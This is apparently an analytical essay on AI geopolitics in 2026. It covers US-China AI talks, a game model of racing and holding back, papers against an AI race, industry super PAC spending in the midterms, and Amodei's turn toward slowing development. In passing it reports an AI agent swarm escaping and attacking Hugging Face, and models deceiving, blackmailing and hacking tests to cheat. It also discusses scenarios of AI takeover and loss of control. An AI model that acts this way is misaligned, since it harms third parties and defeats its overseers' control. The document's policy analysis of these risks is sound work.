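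One of its findings complicates Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. Xinhua celebrated R1 as a sudden arrival that had put China ahead of the United States. Chinese media still spoke of a race in July 2026, when Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. So Chinese writers also describe a race, but like the White House's contest for the largest AI ecosystem, it is mostly about industry and influence, and the partnerships don't bring superintelligence closer.

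### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026 and agreed to open talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). These were the first talks of their kind under Trump. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that when Xi visited Washington in late September, he called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs on it.

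The Chinese and US governments both published what they had agreed in Washington, and their texts nearly match on AI. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, includes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), contains the same two commitments. It calls the technology "super intelligence" and adds that both leaders agreed to use that name, while the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

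The incident channel could be valuable in a crisis. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face in July, someone in Washington could explain that the attack wasn't an act of war. But neither text defines an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

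On 16 November, three days before the leaders met again, the Communist Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication, jacquesthibs reports. In September The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reported that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the dangers that worry researchers at Anthropic. But the *Qiushi* article may express only the journal's own view, and it doesn't call for anyone to slow down.

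Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed that "we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go further than a November 2024 agreement in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

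The official Chinese record contains neither point. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the meeting, Xi calls on both countries to coordinate more closely, guard against the risks of AI and always keep it under human control. Trump suggests more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan, but it is for their relationship as a whole. The account doesn't mention the dialogue or the incident channel from September.

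| Subject | American account | Official Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Agreed in September, next exchange by November | Agreed in September, next exchange in November |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" | Agreed in September | Not included |
| "Joint guardrails" | Agreed in November, according to Trump | Not included |
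| Humans in military decisions that use AI | Agreed in November, according to Bessent | Not included, though Xi asked for AI to stay under human control |

Xinhua's accounts of the two meetings mention no limits on research, training or computing power, and no inspections. "Guardrails" could one day include these, but Trump is unlikely to propose them. At the Shenzhen meeting, he warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

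These talks are weak evidence that China isn't set on racing. Xi gives up nothing by calling for human control, and China, which is short of chips, gains if the United States slows down, so he might say the same things while urging his own companies on. Agreeing to let American inspectors into Chinese data centres would be far more convincing, because he would be giving something up. But the talks do count against a common American argument that limits are pointless because China would never accept them. In September and November 2026, the public objections to international rules came from Washington. Nobody can know whether China would accept limits until an American government offers some.

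### A game of racing and holding back

A game similar to Grace's shows why each government's expectations about the other matter so much. The United States and China each choose whether to race or hold back. The first number in each cell of the table is what the United States gets, and the second is what China gets.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
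| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing is always the better reply. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. China's position is the same, so both race and end up with 1 each, although they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a version of it to explain the view that they reject. (They give each country 2 when both race, but only the order of the numbers matters.)

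The game changes if racing might lead to a loss of control. Suppose this risk lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, and call the chance that the rival holds back *q*. Holding back is then worth 3*q*, because it pays nothing if the rival races. Racing is worth

2*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*.

Holding back is better if 3*q* is greater than 1 + *q*, which means *q* is above one half. So a government should do what it thinks its rival will probably do, whether that is holding back or racing.

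The risk needed to do this depends on how bad the loss of control would be. If it is worth −6, a 20 per cent risk is enough, since 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2. At a 30 per cent risk, racing alone is worth only 1, and holding back is better once *q* is above one third. At 10 per cent, racing alone is worth 3, and holding back is never better. The figures are invented, but the danger has to be fairly large before it changes what a self-interested government should do.

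The game doesn't change the other payoffs, although a race between two countries would be dangerous too. Including that danger wouldn't strengthen the case for racing. If China is racing, an escaped Chinese superintelligence would harm Americans whether or not they had raced as well, so both American payoffs in that column would fall by the same amount and the higher one would stay higher. If a second racer adds to the danger, as it probably would, the case for holding back gets stronger.

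In this second game, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual racing. Two governments that are both afraid of superintelligence could still race towards it if each were convinced that the other would. Rendall and colleagues fear that a mistaken belief that China is racing could do real harm by starting such a race. The belief would lower the American estimate of *q*, and the United States would speed up. Chinese leaders who had been content to sell cheap AI to the rest of the world would then conclude that they should race too.

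Both governments also have to recognise the danger. If only the Americans do, China will still think racing is always better, and the Americans should expect it to race. The article in *Qiushi* may therefore matter more than anything the two presidents said in Shenzhen, because it's a small sign that influential people in Beijing are beginning to recognise the danger.

Verification can change the outcome even if nobody is afraid of superintelligence. Suppose both countries in the first game have promised to hold back, but one races in secret. It gets 4 if nobody notices, but only 1 if inspectors notice in time for the other country to start racing too. With a chance *c* of being caught, cheating is worth 4 − 3*c* on average, which is less than the 3 from holding back once *c* is above one third. So inspections don't have to be perfect to make cheating unattractive. The country that keeps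 its promise would want a better chance of detection than that, though, because it gets nothing if the inspectors fail.

Detecting a secret project in time would be difficult, since Kaplan's evidence suggests that one could be small and quick. Rendall and colleagues also question whether governments would accept the monitoring. Without verification, a leading country can hold back safely only for about as long as its lead lasts, which is roughly the rule Amodei proposes for democracies. The channel set up in September doesn't help much with verification, because it relies on each government to report its own incidents.

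### Two papers against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from four assumptions that advocates of racing must make: AGI is feasible soon, it would give whoever controls it a decisive advantage, a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and somebody else is racing or soon will be. They first grant all four and argue that racing would still be a mistake. They then question whether AGI would be decisive and whether anyone else is racing. This order works well because readers who are convinced that China is racing can't dismiss the whole argument on that ground.

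Their main argument is that racing raises several separate risks of catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. AI with the wrong goals might take over. A small group might use an obedient AGI to rule the world, or a frightened rival might start a war to prevent that. A quick succession of disruptions might weaken society until it collapsed. People might also hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until humans lost overall control, even though each system did as it was told. These risks rest on different assumptions, so rejecting the idea of an AI takeover doesn't rule out the others.

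If each of the five risks had a 3 per cent chance of happening, and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 14 per cent. If slower development cut each to 2 per cent, the total would fall to just under 10 per cent. But slower development wouldn't remove the risks, and some might be nearly as large without a race. For example, people could gradually become dependent on AI even if countries cooperated perfectly. The argument depends on how much racing adds to the risks, and here Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume that a country in a hurry will give up some safety for speed. This seems likely, though nobody knows how much it would give up.

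They also doubt that the winner would get the benefits it expected. If spies can steal its methods, its lead may not last long enough to use. They conclude that encouraging cooperation, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence, offers most of the benefits of racing at much less risk. To advocates of racing who accept this but ask what happens if cooperation fails, they reply that the United States can influence whether China races. That is plausible, but there is little evidence yet about how well such influence works.

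The more recent paper, by the same two philosophers and Matthew Rendall, focuses on relations between states. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers, the first of which is that the United States might lose. People who want to race tend to compare an American victory with a Chinese one without asking how likely each is. If American racing spurs China to race, it may bring about the Chinese victory it was meant to prevent.

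The second danger is war. Competition would push countries to automate weapons faster and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A country falling behind might hand its nuclear launch decisions to AI, as the Soviet Union partly automated its own with a system called the "dead hand". Both governments could also believe they were ahead and expect to win. An AI race would add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

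Rendall and colleagues give two reasons not to overstate this. They think neither country would lightly attack a nuclear-armed rival, and that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The second reason is already weaker. A month after their paper appeared, the Party's own journal published a warning about an intelligence explosion, and the American president proposed guardrails. Leaders who take superintelligence seriously are more likely to be careful with it, but also more likely to fear a rival who seems close to it, and it is hard to get the first effect without the second.

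The third danger, and the worst, is that humans lose control altogether. Aschenbrenner used this danger to argue for racing. He reasoned that a comfortable lead would let the United States use some of that time for safety work at the critical moment, and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan requires China not to attack while it still can, and then to accept American terms or let the United States disarm it with acceptable losses. It also requires an American government that would actually use the lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. A lead may be useful for safety, but a country that has spent years telling itself that every month counts will find it very hard to give up several months of its lead.

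They recommend bringing Chinese experts into international discussions of AI safety and having each country share what it learns about keeping AI under control, which is more modest than a treaty. No government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, for much the same reason. This kind of sharing needs no inspectors, so it could begin while the two governments still disagree on other issues. But methods for controlling AI often make it more useful as well. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research, and it also made ChatGPT good enough to sell. An American official deciding what to share with Beijing would have to distinguish methods that control AI from methods that make it more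 capable, and sometimes the same method does both.

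## The Build American AI campaign and the 2026 midterm elections

The AI industry's political groups also make the China-race claim to the general public, in a much simpler form. Build American AI, which campaigns for the industry's legislative agenda, ran online advertisements asking people to help American AI companies "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home". People had to give their contact details to help, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. These messages concern American leadership in AI and don't mention superintelligence by name, so someone could agree with them and still not want anyone to build it.

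### Two networks and their donors

Build American AI is an offshoot of Leading the Future, the industry's largest super PAC. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it must name its donors and can't coordinate with candidates. Build American AI is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may campaign on issues without naming its donors. Before the first campaign, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Leading the Future would put tens of millions of dollars into the November 2026 midterm elections for Congress, while Build American AI would run advertisements for federal rather than state regulation.

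Leading the Future began in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws, similar to what OpenAI and Google had asked the government for. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). The two men, their firm, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave a combined $125 million (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*). Leading the Future passes most of its money to other groups. By early November it had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million each to Think Big, which works on Democratic races, and American Mission, which works on Republican ones.

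The network's own fundraising totals are hard to check. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Around the middle of the year, Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks this spending, counted only $75.8 million across the network's three super PACs. The rest was presumably a mix of pledges and money held by Build American AI, which had about $50 million in the bank by the end of August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

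Most of that $50 million seems to have come from donors whose names aren't public. Transformer found that Leading the Future had given Build American AI $500,000 by the end of 2025. It may have given more in 2026, but by Koltai's figures, it paid only about $12 million to anyone other than its two party arms.

The rival network, Public First, started a few months after Leading the Future to counter it, and wants stronger safeguards. Its central organisation, Public First Action, is also a 501(c)(4) group, and Anthropic has given it $40 million. It funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and Public First PAC for both. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money. Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready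 for the midterms* (2026).

Anthropic has a business interest in how AI is regulated, just as Leading the Future's donors do. Complying with strict rules costs a large developer less, relative to its size, than it costs a small one, and such rules suit a company that markets itself on safety.

Public First is, if anything, the more secretive of the two about who pays for its election work. Koltai found that Public First Action had passed $24.3 million to its three super PACs, whose filings name Public First Action as the source but not its donors. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic announced its own gifts and barred their use for elections. If that condition covers the whole $40 million, somebody else supplied the $24.3 million, and the public can't tell who. The condition also limits election spending less than it seems to, because a gift that pays for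 a group's other work frees the rest of its budget for campaigns.

Leading the Future is more open about its donors but less open about where its money goes. Sledge found that it had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, so filings show payments to those companies but not who finally received the money. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules. Leading the Future didn't answer The Intercept's request for comment.

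### Paying influencers to talk about China

In May 2026 WIRED reported that the campaign was offering social media influencers $5,000 a video. Its first phase was about American innovation and its second was about China, and it came with a sample script. OpenAI and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies, both said they had not funded it.

Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, said one category in the campaign was "left-leaning female lifestyle and family". It complained that viewers couldn't see who had paid for the advertisements, and that a Republican operative had answered the request for comment about the supposedly left-leaning content. It also repeated a finding by the Midas Project, another watchdog, that Leading the Future was behind a fake news site. Tech Oversight said Republican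 lobbyists ran the site and used AI bots posing as reporters to gather material on critics of the industry.

OpenAI's denial is consistent with the filings, which show that its president, Brockman, and his wife gave their own money to the super PAC, rather than the company's. But Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't confirm either company's statement, and a company that gave nothing can't easily prove it.

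The campaign can reasonably be defended, but its use of influencers weakens that defence. Groups across the political spectrum pay for messages on social media, the law lets a 501(c)(4) group keep its donors private, and American leadership in AI may well be a good thing regardless of who pays to promote it. But while readers of Amodei's essays know that he runs an AI company, someone who watches a mother talk about China between videos on packed lunches has to rely mostly on her sincerity, and a $5,000 fee is directly relevant to judging that. The sample script adds to the problem because several women who appear to have reached the same view independently may all have worked from it.

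Tech Oversight also objected to the content, accusing the super PACs of telling families that they have to choose between national security and their privacy, civil rights and children. Whether families face that choice depends on the rule, as with the companies' lobbying. A rule that keeps chatbots from having certain conversations with children would hardly slow American developers. "Beat China" makes every safeguard look like defeat, which is a clear case of foreclosure.

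By the end of August, Build American AI had turned to data centres, after local opposition to them had become one of the main issues of the midterms. It planned to spend millions of dollars promoting data centres, beginning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

### Candidate advertisements without AI

The super PACs' advertisements for candidates had even less to do with superintelligence. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns from the two networks and found that they often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded advertisements for candidates from both parties. One said that voters could trust Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. Another described Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior".

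Public First's groups did the same. In Texas they supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred with advertisements that did not mention AI and portrayed Trump differently depending on the audience.

Some advertisements came closer to mentioning AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that an American Mission advertisement for Steinmann, a Texas Republican, promised she would "promote and advance American innovation", alongside priorities such as supporting the police and making life more affordable. The newspaper linked the general silence about AI to polls in which most voters were sceptical of it and didn't want data centres near them. In Kansas, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future supported a Republican who lost. It openly praised AI and warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it for their own benefit.

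Super PACs generally talk about whatever will help their candidate, so the silence about AI isn't unusual. But it limits what the industry can claim afterwards. Utah voters who chose McAdams because he opposed Trump weren't expressing an opinion on AI, even if his election pleases Leading the Future. A candidate may also be grateful for help that voters never connected with AI, and that gratitude is probably worth more to the donors than the advertisement's effect on public opinion.

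### The fight over Alex Bores

The two networks fought hardest in the primaries. Sledge's analysis of election filings found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI, and was seeking the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th District.

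By Sataua's figures, which add up to slightly more than Sledge's, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Spending by other groups brought the outside total above $40 million, making this the most expensive House primary of the year. Bores lost in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

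The result was not a clear win for either network. Public First outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one, but its candidate, Bores, still lost. Leading the Future defeated Bores, but the nomination went to another candidate who wanted AI to be safer. If the aim was to deter other state legislators from writing laws like the RAISE Act, his defeat may have been enough, whoever won. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". If so, it may have worked against the campaign's goal of discouraging regulation.

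Spending slowed after June. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, although its network still had $34 million in cash. Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. That is about $3 million of the roughly $59 million the two networks had spent by then. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors money in politics, told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

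*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that the outcome was never in doubt in 105 of the 171 contests in which AI and cryptocurrency groups spent money. This fits Sledge's account better than the guide's finding that 72 per cent of the money went to competitive races, which seems to contradict Sledge's count. But the 72 per cent figure includes close primaries, like the one Bores lost, and spending by cryptocurrency super PACs, which put $64 million into one Senate race in Ohio.

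### Results in November

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats over the whole campaign, according to White, with $50.2 million helping Democrats and $28.8 million helping Republicans. That was a large sum for a single industry, but only about 2 per cent of all outside spending on House and Senate races, which Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* put at $3.69 billion.

The table gives the results in several of the closest races where one of the two networks spent money. The figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

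| Race | Network | Candidate it helped | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.8 million, including a pro-data-centre group's share | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future | Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future | Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | $509,000, in the primary | Lost |
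| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Florida, 25th District | Public First | Scott Singer (Republican) | $857,000 | Lost to Moskowitz |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $274,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First | Rhett Marques (Republican) | $960,000, in the primary | Lost |
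| Colorado, 8th District | Public First | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) | $600,000 against his opponent | Won |

Graham's defeat was the most expensive. White puts the AI money behind her at nearly $4.1 million, a lower figure than Sataua's. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, made an issue of the money and called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that Public First described the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

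The table doesn't support that. The candidate's party alone predicts the result in seven of its eight rows, all but Ricketts's. Public First's Republicans also did badly, including Singer, who had more than three times as much AI money behind him as Moskowitz. If voters were punishing candidates for taking money from opponents of regulation, Singer should have benefited.

The groups' own win totals are even less informative. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains how super PACs produce them by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods the AI groups borrowed, claimed success in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 per cent. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to candidates who lost. Leading the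 Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, so it could produce a high win rate in the same way.

### Local votes on data centres

Voters in 10 states decided directly on data centres in 41 local ballot measures, by CNBC's count. Stan reports that they rejected data centres in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news site Capital B. Opponents complained mainly about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

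These votes are better evidence of opinion than the candidate races, because people were answering one question and their party wasn't on the ballot. But the question was local. Someone who votes against a nearby data centre may use ChatGPT every day and be happy for the next county to have the building. Measures also reach the ballot mostly in places where opponents have already organised, so these 41 are not a representative sample of the country.

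Local opposition to data centres could still affect the development of superintelligence, even when superintelligence isn't the issue. If enough towns refuse to house data centres, companies will build more slowly or go somewhere else. The companies had asked federal officials to speed up construction, but in 2026 much of the resistance came from residents who had never accepted a race with China as a reason for data centres to use their water.

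### What else was on the ballot

The midterms are hard to read as a verdict on the industry's claims, because many other issues also affected the vote. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats to win control of Congress, and that may be right. But leaders of Turning Point USA, a conservative activist group whose candidates also did badly, blamed an unpopular war with Iran, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Turning Point USA Bet On the Midterms and Lost* (2026). They had an obvious reason to blame something other than themselves, but they also pointed out that many Republicans without their support had lost by similar margins, which is the right kind of comparison for judging whether the group was at fault.

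The same comparison works for AI money. Graham lost in South Carolina even though AI groups had spent more than $4 million supporting her, but Republicans also lost Senate races in Iowa and Kansas, where those groups had spent only $171,000 and $81,000. Her defeat therefore needs no special explanation. In *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, Yglesias (2026) adds that the national result was a little more than four points more Democratic than public information had suggested. Graham lost by 4.4 points, and a Republican who looked level with her opponent the day before the election could have lost by about that much even if data centres had played no part in the race.

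AI may still have made a difference, because dislike of the industry may be one reason the whole country moved towards the Democrats. If it lost Republicans votes in both Kansas and South Carolina, comparing the two states would hide the effect. Nobody can observe how people would have voted without the data centres or the war.

Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026), published just before the vote, uses campaigns' behaviour as evidence instead. It counted 136 races for Congress and governor with advertisements about AI or the accountability of technology companies, which cost perhaps $60 million in total. From 2020 to 2024, it had found only two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies. It argues that campaigns test messages carefully before paying to broadcast them, so more than 130 campaigns would not have chosen this message unless it worked.

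That is a good argument, and in some ways stronger than one based on the election results, because a campaign's private testing can separate the effect of one message from the rest of the election. But it shows only that professionals expected the message to help, and the message was broad. Tech Oversight's examples include an advertisement linking the governor of Nevada to Elon Musk and another attacking a senator over tax breaks for Meta. A few candidates warned about the dangers of AI, but the most common themes were the cost of living and corruption in Washington. Someone who votes against tax breaks for Mark Zuckerberg may still want him to build superintelligence.

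The industry's advertising can't count as a failed test of its claims either, because most of it didn't make them. The influencers talked about China, but they weren't standing for election, and the advertisements for candidates were mostly about Trump. The spending may have had another purpose. In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Sledge suggests that the groups supported candidates in safe seats to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a few members who can block regulation may be as useful as members who can pass laws. In July, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, had described the aim as "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". Such members are useful to the industry even if the public never accepts its view. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, and the new Congress will have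 to decide whether federal law should override the states' rules on AI.

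## Amodei's change of position on slowing down

In January 2026 Amodei, the head of one of the largest AI companies, wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". In September, while the industry's super PACs were preparing for the midterms, he gave up part of the claim that superintelligence is inevitable, writing that developers must improve their models more slowly. No government had in the meantime created the means of enforcement that he had found missing in January. His change of position is therefore a good test of how much the claim rested on facts about the technology and how much on what he expected other people to do.

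### The January position

In his January essay, Amodei called AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", and argued that a serious slowdown was impossible because the recipe for building AI is simple and authoritarian states are determined to build it. He wanted governments to start with limited rules, because regulation can destroy economic value, often backfires, and coerces people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right. But he saw "a decent chance" that much stronger action would eventually be justified. Such action would require stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger", and enough detail about the danger for governments to write rules that address it.

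If the stronger action was to include slowing down, these two positions don't fit together well. If rivals make a slowdown impossible, evidence of danger can help only by changing what they do, and in that case their behaviour was never as fixed as "untenable" implies. Amodei came close to this point when he called the belief that AI will inevitably destroy humanity "false and self-fulfilling". The belief that nobody will ever agree to slow down can also be self-fulfilling, as Grace's game showed.

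### The employees' letter

By the summer, Amodei's emphasis had begun to shift. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, another 2026 essay, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In July he signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by employees of AI companies. The blogger Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

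The letter had 1,224 signatories within about a day. They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

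They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which helps to explain who signed. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed as well, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. By a count that Mowshowitz quotes, the signatories made up 9.8 per cent of the staff at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. So most employees didn't sign, though many senior researchers did. The total was nearly 1,400 by mid-September, according to two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*

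Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought the letter was too soft. He objected that the phrase "To realize AI's potential" presents AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care, when its potential includes wiping people out. Mowshowitz agrees with some of this but thinks the letter needed vague wording to get so many signatures.

Amodei's change of view on enforcement matters more to the inevitability claim than his change of tone. In January he gave the lack of an enforcement mechanism as a reason why slowing down couldn't work. In July he signed a letter that treats this lack as a problem that governments and engineers could solve.

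### Why Amodei changed his mind

In September Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was recursive self-improvement, which he thought could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control AI if nobody restrained it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of agents. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic and other companies had had similar, less severe incidents, and he thought every developer should act as if the attack had been its own.

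Both are reasons to want a slowdown, but Amodei's objection in January was that a slowdown wasn't possible, and neither reason explains how that changed. More danger makes a slowdown more feasible only indirectly, by making other companies and governments more willing to cooperate.

Amodei did not support the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023, and he says it would have achieved nothing useful. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world, deceive people to any great extent or carry out cyberattacks, so using them to study the risks would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong, and he thinks an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the danger.

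This is a reasonable defence of his position in 2023, although governments could have used a pause to write laws and train inspectors, which didn't require dangerous models. It doesn't explain his position in January 2026, because by then, as he wrote at the time, researchers had seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat by hacking software, and AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. He expected that feedback loop to "accelerate rapidly in the coming months and years".

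A better defence is that Amodei had set a condition for changing his position. In January he said that stronger action should wait for evidence of concrete danger, and six months later one company's agents attacked another company. It is consistent to set such a condition and then change position when it is met. But this defends only his view of when a slowdown would be worthwhile. He had also said that a slowdown couldn't be done, and he seems to have been too confident about that.

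### Three steps and the first replies

Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance unchecked. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Companies would keep training models throughout.

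Amodei's essay appeared on a Saturday morning. By that night, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed with him, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, in a reply quoted by Reece (2026) in *Pacing the frontier*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, had opposed the idea two days earlier.

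Governments were much less willing. Leicht and Singer report that Trump showed no interest and that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". Singer thought the Chinese reaction came partly from a fear of American containment and could change once Chinese companies saw similar dangers in their own models. Later that month the two governments did agree to talk about AI risks. Some American and British commentators shared Trump's view. Leavy (2026) sided with him against the companies in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

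Amodei's competitors gave up very little by agreeing with him in a post. Leicht says they would next have to define a safe pace, perhaps by what models can do, by computing power, or by how a company divides its resources between running current models and developing new ones. They would then need some way to check on one another, and eventually a law to bind any company that refused. Competition law is an obstacle because it generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. That rule normally protects customers, but in this case it could let Trump block an agreement he disliked.

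### What he dropped and what he kept

Amodei kept more of his January argument than his change of tone suggests. He still thinks many groups can build powerful AI. He still expects competition to push companies the wrong way unless others join in, which is why a company can take only the first of his three steps alone. In November he again called stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable".

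Amodei dropped the premise that democracies can't slow down by much even if their companies act together. In January he thought chip controls left room for only "a slight moderation". A slowdown of a year or two is far more than that when a swarm might be able to take over the internet within a year. He also weakened the premise that nobody could persuade authoritarian states to hold back, since he now wants governments to try.

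Events in 2026 were already hard to reconcile with the premise Amodei dropped. Parekh recalls that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. That limited sales rather than research, but a government that can withdraw a product at short notice has more control over its companies than the January argument implied. The replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis are weak evidence that they will slow down. They are better evidence about what had been stopping them, because the recipe for AI had not become more complicated since January, while how much danger the companies saw and what they could expect of each other had changed.

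### Slowing by the size of the lead

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that, in the September essay, Amodei says democracies can slow AI development only by the amount of the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. His reason is that the Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI and, if they avoided that, could "militarily dominate democracies".

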